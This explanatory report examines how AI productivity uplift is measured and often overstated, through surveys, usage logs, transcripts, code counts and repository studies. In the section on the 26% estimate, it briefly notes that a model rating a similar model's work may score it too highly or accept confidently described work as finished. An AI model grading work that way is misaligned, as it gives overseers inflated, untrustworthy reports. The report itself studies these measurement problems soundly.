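- How many months would it have taken you, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
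- How many people "just like you", but without AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have delivered without AI?

The medians for these three questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR had expected the speed estimates to be higher because of task substitution, and was surprised that the difference wasn't larger.

METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3x for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x for March 2027. The recalled figure matches what developers in the 2025 trial said at the time, which was equivalent to 1.25x and 1.32x. It is also consistent with Rethink Priorities' *LLM industry survey* (2025), in which technology workers expected only a modest loss of productivity if they lost access to language models (an uplift of 1.3x implies a 23% loss). So people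 may remember their old opinions accurately, even if those opinions were wrong, as they were for the trial's developers.

### Checks on the answers

Asking about value in three ways let METR check for inconsistencies. Someone who would have needed two months to do last month's work without AI should say that they would have delivered about half the value without it, but answers to these two questions differed noticeably. The hiring question also did not clearly produce the highest numbers, as METR had expected it to because several people have to coordinate and one person doesn't. Many respondents may have given a general impression of how much AI helps instead of working through each question.

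Answers to the value questions were moderately correlated. METR gave each response points for signs of carelessness, such as claiming longer experience with AI agents than with language models, and dropped the 10 worst of 359 responses. About two-thirds of respondents showed at least one such sign, most often an impossible division of their working time. Stricter or looser filtering made little difference to most results, though the 3x median for speed was sensitive to it.

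Consistent answers can't show that a belief is true, because a person who wrongly believes that AI doubles their output will still give consistent answers (two months, two people and one half). METR therefore looked for evidence beyond the answers themselves.

METR's staff reported the lowest value gains of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected for their own optimism. METR leans weakly towards this explanation, but the staff may have overcorrected, or their work may leave less room for AI to help.

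METR then reviewed the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two more because their descriptions of what agents could do seemed implausible. A fifth did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the last two. The review is a good reason to distrust averages that a few extreme answers can raise, but it's weak evidence about the typical respondent. METR's own staff had also given the lowest answers, and METR acknowledges that this kind of review leaves room for bias.

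In a further check, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. If workers bore the whole loss of output, a 29% sacrifice would correspond to an uplift of 1/(1 − 0.29), or 1.4, and an uplift of 2 would justify giving up half. The 1.4 figure matches the lowest value median, but probably by luck, because employers receive most of the value of extra output and employees have little reason to pay for it in full. METR calls the evidence weak. Some respondents offered more than their entire pay, and METR had to rely on a Claude model's guesses at their salaries.

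### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they said that Claude made them 50% more productive, up from 20% a year earlier, and that they used it in 59% of their work, up from 28%. The questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, offered ranges such as "40-60% more done in the same time", with six ranges for gains and only one option for any loss. The top range was "more than 100%", and 14% of staff chose it. Counting those people as 200% more productive instead of 100% would add 14 points to the average, so the 50% figure depends partly on the value the researchers assigned to the top range.

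Anthropic describes the change over the year as more than a doubling. This is true of the gain, which rose from 20% to 50%, but the uplift itself rose by 25%, from 1.2 to 1.5. As a cross-check, Anthropic offers a 67% increase in merged pull requests per engineer per day when its engineers adopted Claude Code. Both measures rose, but the pull request figure is a change over time, so the matching survey figure is the 25% rise in uplift, not the reported 50% gain.

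The figure of about 4x given at the start is the median response to the March 2026 poll. Anthropic asked 130 research staff to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, with what they would have produced without any AI. The comparison covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. Anthropic found the median plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases.

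| Who answered | When | What they judged | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 developers in METR's trial | 2025 | Time on the trial's tasks | 1.25 (measured: 0.84) |
| 132 Anthropic staff | August 2025 | Amount done in the same time | 1.5 (mean) |
| 349 technical workers | February to April 2026 | Value of work | 1.4 to 2 (medians) |
| The same 349 | February to April 2026 | Speed | 3 (median) |
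| 130 Anthropic research staff | March 2026 | Output on projects they would have done anyway | About 4 (median) |

Anthropic's staff had a stronger model than METR's respondents and more practice using it, so their higher number needn't be an exaggeration. But they also answered a very different question. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that "4x" could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. It could also mean something much stronger, that AI is as useful to the company as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The Redwood piece puts the uplift in this second sense at about 1.55, which it calls a low-confidence guess, and suggests that Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in detail would probably say something closer to 1.5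 than to 4.

Anthropic's follow-up on other staff claims gives some support to the idea that reflection lowers the numbers. In a separate survey of 18 people, one said that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic suspected that discussing the question with respondents would lower this count, as it had with the previous model. In the first weeks of internal use, staff also credited the model with several major research contributions. Anthropic followed up on each and found that the contribution was real but smaller than first thought or different in kind. However, it checked only the positive claims, and the most impressive early reports on any subject tend to look weaker when checked.

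### Where the errors come from

The most basic difficulty is that respondents know roughly how long a task took with AI but have to imagine how long it would have taken without it. Any error in this counterfactual estimate carries over into the reported uplift, as it would in the JavaScript interpreter example. The comparison also gets harder with time, because respondents have to rely on older memories of their own speed without AI. METR's respondents had been programming with AI for 19 months on average, and an Anthropic employee quoted in the company's 2026 article had written no code personally for about five months.

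Respondents must also decide which tasks to judge. The researcher in the opening example, whose coding became four times as fast while her meetings stayed the same, could truthfully answer 4 for her coding, 2.5 for the work she does now or 1.6 for the work she did before. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about their current tasks, which in her case would give 2.5 rather than 1.6. Some questions in Anthropic's 2025 questionnaire encouraged this, since they were about time and output "for tasks where you currently use Claude".

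Task substitution makes the choice of basket of tasks matter more. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a forty-hour week building a small website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand. If AI doesn't speed up the other 90% of the week, the speed uplift is 0.9 + (30 × 0.1) = 3.9. But the academic's output is hardly more valuable, unless the website matters a great deal.

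Anthropic's 2025 survey gives a rough idea of how common such work was. Staff said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. Claude was involved in 59% of their work, so this additional work made up about 16% of everything they did. If their total output was 1.5 times what it had been before, the rest of their work came to 1.26 times their old output, and about half of the reported gain was additional work. The 2026 poll's question covered only projects people would have done regardless, which should have removed some of this effect, but it could not exclude dashboards and extra experiments within those projects.

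People may also report how the work felt. In 2025, Anthropic's staff said that they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. Relief from boring work is a real benefit, but it doesn't mean the work was done faster. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) shows that satisfaction and time saved can differ widely. Of 2,898 engineers who answered questions about GitHub Copilot, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, yet around 60% reported saving less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied but reported saving only half an hour a week, while more than 100 were neutral or dissatisfied despite reporting savings of over two hours a week.

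People can also overestimate a speedup because they remember the moment when a model writes a page of working code better than the minutes they spent waiting for it and tidying up afterwards. They may also leave out the tasks that AI didn't speed up.

Finally, the people who reply may differ from those who don't. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered its survey. For example, METR might email 1,000 developers, 600 with a true uplift of 1.2 and 400 with a true uplift of 2, so that the median is 1.2. If 8 of the first group and 12 of the second reply, the response rate is 2% and the median reported uplift is 2, even though everyone answered correctly. METR paid about 70% of its respondents, which may have attracted some people with no strong opinion, but half of the sample regularly used Claude Code.

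Anthropic had better response rates. Of its 132 replies in 2025, 64 came from messaging 207 people directly and 68 from posts on internal channels, where enthusiasts are more likely to respond. However, the survey was not anonymous, so respondents may have felt pressure to rate their employer's product highly. METR's staff may have felt the opposite pressure, since their employer is known for finding that people overestimate AI.

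Most of these errors raise the reported figure, but some can lower it. A person who thinks only about time saved may overlook improvements in the quality of their work, or projects that would have been impossible without AI.

### What self-reports are good for

Surveys remain attractive because they cost little per person. METR paid its survey respondents about $49,000 in total, or $140 each, while the developers' time in the 2025 trial cost about $4,600 per person. A poll on a company's internal chat costs almost nothing, and the company can repeat it with every new model. Surveys can also reach founders, managers and researchers whose work no one has managed to randomize. Redwood's writer considers a careful survey one of the best sources available on unreleased models.

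Self-reports could get the level of uplift wrong and still be informative about changes or rankings. If everyone overstates their uplift by the same factor, the factor cancels when a forecaster compares two years. METR's survey respondents said that their uplift had grown from 1.3 to 2, a factor of 1.54. Measured uplift grew by a similar factor, 1.45, from the original 16 developers to the ten who returned for METR's late-2025 trial. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because the groups and dates differ and the measured factor is very uncertain. The survey respondents also gave both figures in one sitting, so anyone who felt that AI had improved could express this by choosing a lower number for the past.

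The direction of change at Anthropic has more support. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The company was also closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts, counts that are harder to inflate than the amount of code. However, nobody assigned the tools at random, and people may adopt them just when they have more work to do.

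However, the developers in the 2025 trial were wrong about the direction of the effect, and theirs is the only case anyone has checked directly. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of studies of coding assistants, found that positive results outnumbered neutral and negative ones overall. This pattern was strongest for perceived productivity, while objective measurements and statistical tests produced substantially more neutral and negative results. The review attributes part of this difference to positively framed questions, which can hide a loss. A developer whom AI has slowed down can only disagree that it helped, and a developer who saw no effect would give the same answer.

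There is even less evidence that self-reports rank people correctly. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) cites research in which the share of AI suggestions that developers accepted predicted their perceived productivity better than other measures did. Perceived productivity therefore tracks something software can record, but developers can accept a suggestion without benefiting from it. The 2025 trial can't test this ranking because it had only about fifteen tasks per developer, too few to tell which developers AI had helped most.

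### Better questions and better respondents

METR mainly advises AI companies to define the quantity carefully and to ask about value instead of speed. It would also shorten its own questionnaire, which many respondents found tiring.

METR also recommends asking managers, or researchers who study productivity, before asking individual engineers. Managers often decide whether AI tools are worth their cost, and they can see whether a team's extra output was useful. But they can't see what would have happened without the tools either, and a manager who judges by the number of merged changes would give an estimate with the same faults as that proxy. Redwood's writer would go further and survey employees who understand the different meanings of uplift rather than a representative sample, preferably with an outside party running the survey.

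Two of METR's other proposals would make the answers easier to check. One is to survey the same people again in March 2027 and compare what they report then with the 2.5x they now expect for that date. The other would add a real test to the salary question. After people state how much they would need to be paid to go without AI for a month, METR would take AI away from some of them.

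## Usage rates, AI's share of the work, and time savings read from transcripts

Surveys depend on people's memories, but AI tools log who used them, for how long and what they produced. Logs are cheap to collect and can cover everyone in a company. However, they only record work done with AI, so anyone who estimates uplift from them still has to guess what people would have achieved without it.

### Users, hours and tokens

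The simplest logs record the number of users and the time they spend. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week in the tool, and that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's research organisation run for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

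People who keep using a tool presumably expect it to be worth the cost, but a small time saving may be enough to justify that cost. Suppose a subscription costs a developer $200 a month and her time is worth $60 an hour. She should keep it if she expects to save three hours and twenty minutes a month, about 2% of her working time, and she would make the same choice if she expected to save half her working time. If her employer pays for the subscription, she needs to save even less. Her expectation may also be wrong, as it was for the developers in METR's early 2025 trial.

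More intensive use doesn't necessarily mean more benefit either. If a better model finishes in one hour what used to take three, users might spend less time in the tool, or they might give it more work. Comparisons of use between places have similar problems. In its January Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that Denmark used Claude about twice as much as its working-age population would predict. Among US states, the share of workers in computer and mathematical jobs accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation in use per person, so high use in a state largely reflects the kinds of jobs people have there.

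Usage trends can also reverse. The share of Claude.ai conversations in which people handed over a task with little back-and-forth rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August. Extending that trend would have given 44% for November, but the share fell to 32%. Anthropic suggests that new product features may have encouraged people to collaborate with Claude instead.

OpenAI's 3.1 agent workdays per researcher workday equal about 25 hours of running time. If an agent's hour were worth as much as a researcher's, total output would be 4.1 times what the researchers produce alone. If it were worth a tenth as much, total output would be 1.31 times as high. The running time is the same in both cases and, as Popular AI points out, doesn't measure discoveries or successful experiments. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its usage figures. In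 a November follow-up with the same main title, OpenAI lists agent usage as an input to research, alongside its cost relative to human labour. That seems right, since running more agents costs money and doesn't by itself show that they achieved anything.

### When employers reward use

Some companies have turned usage into a competition measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each about four characters long. Fortune (2026) reported that an employee at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by tokens used, and that the total passed 60 trillion in 30 days. That is about 700 million tokens per worker. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* gives the top user's figure as 281 billion, around 400 times the average if it covers the same month. Some employees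 left agents running for hours to raise their numbers.

Usage is harder to interpret when it is rewarded. A developer who runs an agent probably expects it to help with her work, but if usage is rewarded, she may run it for the title of "Token Legend" or because she thinks her manager is watching. Fortune cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. This can happen even without an official reward. Amazon told its staff that token use would not count in performance reviews, but several employees said they worried that managers looked at it anyway.

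Amazon has since closed its leaderboard. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* reports new guidelines under which usage is not the goal, but Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, reports that the company has not abandoned such metrics. Other employers are cutting back because their AI costs rose without a similar rise in productivity, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). Neither the earlier rise in token counts at these companies nor any future fall would show how useful AI is.

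### The share of code written by AI

AI's share of the code seems closer to uplift, because it concerns what people produce. But companies count it in different ways. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% for May 2026 was the share of lines merged into production code that the company could attribute to Claude. Its leaders had publicly said 90% or more, which included scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is conservative, because the attribution system misses some of Claude's lines and other software automatically generates some of the remainder. A forecaster comparing one company's 80% with another's 90% would therefore need to check what each had counted before treating the difference as progress.

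It is tempting to reason that if AI writes 90% of the code, engineers have only a tenth of the work left and can do ten times as much. That would be true only if AI's code took none of their time. In practice they have to explain what they want, check the result and fix it. Let s be AI's share of the code, and let c be the time an engineer spends on each line that AI writes, as a fraction of the time she would need to write it herself. If she produces the same kind of code as before, her uplift on coding is

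1 / ((1 − s) + s × c).

| Time spent per AI line, compared with writing it (c) | Uplift if AI writes 80% | Uplift if AI writes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

A 90% share could therefore mean anything from a slowdown to a tenfold speedup. Unless she spends very little time on each AI line, that time matters much more than the share. This is uplift on only the coding part of her day.

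The table also assumes that she would have written all of this code anyway. If she writes her usual 100 lines by hand and has AI add 900 lines of dashboards, AI's share is again 90%, but her usual work is no faster. Redwood Research guessed that a 90% share would mean an uplift of less than 2 for engineers because AI makes it easy to generate code of very little value. Anthropic's August risk report is at least consistent with that guess. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the merged code, yet the company did not believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

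AI can also be very useful while writing almost no code. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude tested one setting after another until it found the debugging flag responsible. The company says this took about two hours and would normally have taken two or three days. The fix for a fault like this may be a single line, which would barely change AI's share of the code.

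### The estimate that Claude led 26% of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate covers research as well as code.

The scale behind this estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks, but its descriptions of research jobs are too vague to track automation. Epoch AI, a research group, therefore listed more than sixty tasks in AI research, such as watching training runs for problems, and rated how far AI automates each one:

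- 0: AI is not used.
- 1: AI is occasionally convenient.
- 2: AI assists, and a person does most of the driving and reviews everything.
- 3: AI collaborates, doing large parts of the task under close direction.
- 4: AI leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves.
- 5: AI works autonomously, with little or no human involvement.

Epoch's researchers rated the work by their own judgement and call the exercise "quite subjective". Anthropic used its own models as raters. This makes it feasible to rate a great deal of work, but a model may rate a similar model's work too highly, or count a task as finished because it was described confidently. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor such metrics.

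Even if every rating were right, the rise from under 1% to 26% could exaggerate the change. If all of the work had been at level 3 in February and 26% of it had moved up to level 4 by August, the average rating would have risen only from 3 to 3.26. If all of the work had instead moved from level 0 to level 3, the share led by AI would have stayed at zero, though this would probably have been a much bigger change for the researchers.

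The uplift from AI's 26% share of the work depends on what would have happened to that work without AI. If people used to do all of it and now spend no time on it, they can put their hours into the other 74%, and output rises by a factor of 1/0.74, or 1.35. If nobody would have done it and it is worth a tenth as much as other work, the uplift is only 1.04. Both figures leave out AI's help with the other 74%. If AI also doubles people's speed there, the 1.35 becomes 2.7. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog dismisses the "fraction of work done by AIs" as a measure because having AI changes what work a company does.

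AI's share also depends on which part of the work one counts. Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from the general public and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, so Claude's share was about 30% of the first kind and 80% of the second. The 30% is more relevant to forecasting when AI could run research without people, because people still make most of the decisions about what to do.

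### Time savings from METR's transcripts

Transcripts, the full records of people's sessions with an AI agent, contain enough detail to estimate how long each job would have taken by hand. In February 2026, METR published an analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January. For each person and day, the analyst calculated a time savings factor:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

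The analyst estimated the time each person spent with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. Someone who typed at 9:02, 9:07 and 9:31 would be credited with twenty minutes. A window counted once even if the person was directing several agents in it. The method can overestimate the time, because one short message counts as ten minutes, or underestimate it, because half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing isn't counted.

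GPT-4o first summarised what the agent had done, keeping the code changes intact. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same successful output without AI. Its instructions were to give no credit for failed or abandoned work, setting up agents, or fixing trivial bugs that the agent itself had introduced.

The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13, allowing for chance variation between days. The table shows METR's central estimate for each person. The last column spreads the savings over an eight-hour day, assuming AI saved no time on anything else.

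| Staff member | Hours in Claude Code per active day | Main agents running at once | Time savings factor | Uplift over an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.3 | 2.3 | 11.6 | (over eight hours) |
| B | 4.1 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| C | 3.9 | 1.4 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| D | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| E | 3.0 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| F | 3.2 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| G | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

For most of the staff, the whole-day figure is much smaller than the factor, and it applies only to days when they used Claude Code. G used it on just 11 days that month. The figure also measures uplift on the tasks they do now, which normally overstates the gain in value.

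Staff member A was the exception. He often had more than ten terminal sessions open, wrote detailed plans, and let agents run for an hour or more while he started others. In one session, he typed two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. The judge estimated that this would have taken a person 785 minutes. The method counted about four minutes of his time, giving a time-savings factor of 196. Over the month, his hours and overall factor imply roughly 3,400 hours of ordinary engineering, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. The analyst doubts that a tenfold time saving means ten times the value, and suspects that the extra tasks people take on when they run many agents may be worth less.

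### Checking the judge

The analyst compared GPT-5's time estimates with 34 made by people. Four staff members estimated how long 26 of their own sessions would have taken without AI, and one estimated another eight from the code changes and task descriptions alone. On average, the model's estimates were within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and the correlation between them was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic had reported correlations of 0.46 to 0.48 for a Claude model that estimated how long software tasks would take from their tickets.

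A high correlation shows that the judge model's estimates separated long jobs from short ones, but it would be just as high if every estimate were doubled. In most of the 34 cases, the model's estimate was longer than the person's. The human figures were also guesses, because nobody had done the jobs by hand, so the check can't show whether both sets of estimates were wrong in the same way. With errors this large, G's factor of 2.1 could easily mean no time saving, while A's 11.6 probably reflects a real one.

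METR also asked several staff members at the end of a working day how much faster Claude Code had made that day's tasks. All of their answers were below the central estimate from the transcripts, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. This is surprising because people have tended to overestimate their own speedups.

### Why the result is a soft upper bound

The analyst calls each factor a "soft upper bound" on that person's true uplift, because most of the known errors make the factor too high. The judge tended to count a session as a success if the person left without complaining. It read each session separately, so it could count the same job twice if the first attempt failed and the person started again. It also estimated how long the work would take a generic experienced engineer, but METR's staff specialise and would have been quicker at their usual work.

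Task substitution probably matters more. One staff member assessed eight code changes and would not have done three and a half of them without AI. Those made up about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without AI. If that person's factor were 5, only 2.65 of it would come from work that would have happened anyway. The uplift in value on these tasks would then be between 2.65, if the extra work was worthless, and 5, if it was all worth the time it would have taken by hand.

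The bound is soft because some errors can make the measured factor too low. The transcripts leave out chat assistants and other coding agents, so someone who gained more from those than from Claude Code could have a total uplift above the measured factor. The analyst thinks this unlikely for these seven people. The factor also leaves out improvements in quality, unless the judge considered them when estimating how long the work would take.

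### Anthropic's larger samples

METR took its definition of the factor from Anthropic's work on Claude conversations. Anthropic has far more transcripts but can't ask the users what their work was for. Its January Economic Index added an estimate of whether Claude had succeeded at each task, and found that Claude was less likely to succeed at tasks that would take a person longer.

That pattern can inflate an average time saving considerably. If nine tasks would each take ten minutes without AI and a tenth would take eight hours, the long task accounts for 84% of the total time and is also the most likely to have failed. If a judge wrongly counts it as a success, most of the estimated saving is false, even though the other nine judgements were right.

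Anthropic's June analysis of Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people measured the size of a task by estimating what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, based on real job postings. The average estimate rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. This suggests that people were giving Claude larger or harder jobs, but it doesn't measure time saved, because the analysis doesn't compare the price with the hours people spent. The estimates also don't show that users would have been willing to pay those prices. Anthropic describes the prices as coarse and uses them mainly for comparisons over time.

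In the same analysis, the success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Among users with at least intermediate expertise, 91% to 92% of sessions succeeded at least partly, but only 28% to 33% met the stricter standard of "verified success", which requires hard evidence such as passing tests or committed work. Suppose the sessions would have a time savings factor of 5 if all of them had succeeded. Giving full credit to every session that succeeded at least partly would reduce the factor to about 4.6, and counting only verified successes would reduce it to about 1.5. The true figure is probably between the two, because partial successes may leave a lot to do and many useful sessions end without a test or a commit. Anthropic can't narrow this range from transcripts alone, since it doesn't observe whether people used the code or threw it away.

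## Commits, pull requests and lines of code

Unlike a transcript, a code repository holds a dated record of the lines, commits and pull requests that developers kept, and the releases (packaged versions for users) they built from them. The record starts before AI tools existed, so researchers have a baseline that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But AI raises some of these counts far more than others, so a forecaster has to decide which of them, if any, reflects the value of the work.

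### More lines, slower work

Lines of code are the easiest of these measures to count, but probably the worst guide to uplift. Ten developers in METR's early 2025 trial added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as the central estimate, though he calls it "sketchy".

Tasks in that trial took 19% longer with AI. A developer who adds 1.83 times as many lines in 1.19 times the time writes about 1.5 times as many lines per hour (1.83/1.19). A company that tracked lines per hour would therefore have reported a gain of about 50% while its developers were finishing tasks more slowly. Even at the bottom of the interval for lines added, it would have reported a gain of about 3% (1.22/1.19 ≈ 1.03). The calculation is rough because the slowdown comes from all sixteen developers and the line counts from ten.

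The trial assigned AI at random, so it is a rare case where researchers can see that AI moved a code count and a measured outcome in opposite directions.

### From lines to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, and estimated AI's effect at six stages between the first line of code and the release. They identified when each developer started using an AI tool from usage data provided by Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and from traces that AI tools leave in public repositories.

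Because the tools weren't assigned at random, the study matched each adopter with a comparison developer who had been about as active and had made a pull request on the same date one year earlier. Going back a year keeps developers who were using AI without leaving a trace out of the comparison group. Requiring a pull request on that date helps account for the fact that people often adopt a new tool at the start of a busy period, when they would have written more code anyway.

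The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to each developer's earlier average. For agents that work alone, it includes only what the agents produced.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a developer | Agents working alone | All three added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3x |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9x |
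| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5x |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5x |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none possible | 1.3x |

The study's headline figures, 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases, come from the last column. They are sums across different groups of people, since the autocomplete users subscribed in 2022 and the agent users started in 2025.

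They are also averages of percentages, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a professional who goes from 100 to 200. Agents working alongside a developer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The lower figure is better for a forecast about professionals.

To check whether the busy spells could still explain the results, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a 23% rise. Even if Docker itself caused none of that rise, most of the 109% rise for agents would remain.

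The figure for releases is less secure than the others, because it covers only developers who had published a release shortly before they adopted the tool. It also varies by product. Among people who adopted Claude Code, commits tripled and releases rose by 29%. Among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex, commits rose by 94% and releases by 0.2%, with a standard error of about four points. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* describes pull requests as an incomplete measure but "a close proxy" for shipping features. For Codex users, pull requests rose by 62%, and it is hard to see where the features went if releases did not increase. (Perhaps each release contained more.)

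### Why the gains fade

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing and testing. If AI multiplies the previous stage's output by A and the human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is how heavily the stage depends on the previous stage's output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is high, plentiful code makes up for scarce reviewers, but when σ is near zero, more of either code or review is useless without more of the other.

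They fitted the model to autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines, and got θ ≈ 0.75 and σ ≈ 0.25, so ρ is −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines by 3.28. Putting 3.28 into the formula gives a factor of 1.54 for files, and putting 1.54 back in gives 1.30 for commits. Three more rounds reduce the factor to 1.09 for releases, compared with a measured 1.10.

With the same parameters, an infinite supply of code would raise releases by only 9.5%, and tripling the lines of code would produce almost all of that increase. Agents working alongside developers raised releases by 20%, so they must have helped at later stages too. Demirer and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over more of those stages.

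The model probably understates the benefit of extra code in one respect. It holds human effort at each stage fixed, but a developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing.

### What downloads miss

A release may still find no users, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. New apps on Apple's store ran at 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and reached about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Google's store had been shrinking and began to recover. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. But when they added up the use that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months, the total was flat on Apple's and Google's stores and falling on Chrome's, where it had been falling before. (Apple doesn't publish downloads, so they counted ratings there.)

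People have limited time for apps, so a better app may replace a worse one without raising the total time they spend on them. Demirer and colleagues reject this explanation because a larger share of new apps now fail to attract even a small audience. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

That argument is weaker than they suggest, because the number of successful apps can rise even when a larger share fail. If 21% of 40,000 new apps a month used to pass ten ratings and 14% of 100,000 do so now, the number passing has risen from 8,400 to 14,000 a month. People may have more usable apps to choose from, even if each has fewer users.

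Downloads also leave out most of what professional developers do. Bank payment systems and the code that trains AI models never appear in an app store, and an update that fixes a popular app doesn't count as a new app. The marketplace figures are good evidence that AI had not set off a boom in the use of new consumer software by spring 2026, but weak evidence about what a developer's extra work is worth to an employer.

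### A company that set out to double its pull requests

Inside a company, researchers can see private code and follow the same people for years. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a mid-sized firm that makes customer-support software, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The firm did not limit spending on AI tools.

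The firm met its target of doubling pull requests. Active developers averaged 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Other things also changed at the firm over that period, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. This cancels out anything that affected everyone, such as the target itself. After this adjustment, output rose by a factor of 1.46 at April 2026 levels of AI use, with a jump of about 12% when a developer started using AI and further growth as they used it more.

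It is still uncertain how much of the doubling is due to AI. Averaged over all the months since adoption, the effect in this comparison is 1.22. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put it at 1.14 and 1.18, though the 1.18 could be due to chance. He and colleagues argue that such methods understate an effect that grows over time. There is also a downward bias, because 36 of the 113 developers they classed as never using AI had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written.

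The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, even though announcing a target for pull requests encourages people to split their work into smaller ones. Longer hours account for at most a fifth of the gain. So the developers were probably not inflating the count, although, given METR's trial, more lines in a pull request are only weak evidence of more work.

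Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. METR's first trial used mature projects, which may partly explain why it found no speedup.

Both studies found that the effects grew over the months, but they explain the growth differently. Demirer and colleagues credit better models. Among the earliest Claude Code users, the effect on commits jumped after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The effect never rose among the autocomplete users of 2022, whose model stayed the same. The study by He and colleagues found that output grew with a developer's accumulated use. They tried to separate this from the effect of new models but couldn't, because a made-up release date in August 2025 produced as large an effect as the real ones. The cause matters for a forecast because gains from practice would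 eventually level off, while gains from better models might not.

### What reverts miss

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because it broke something. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all the firm's pull requests while output doubled. If AI had filled the firm's software with bad code, that share should have risen, so the fall is evidence, though narrow, against a collapse in quality.

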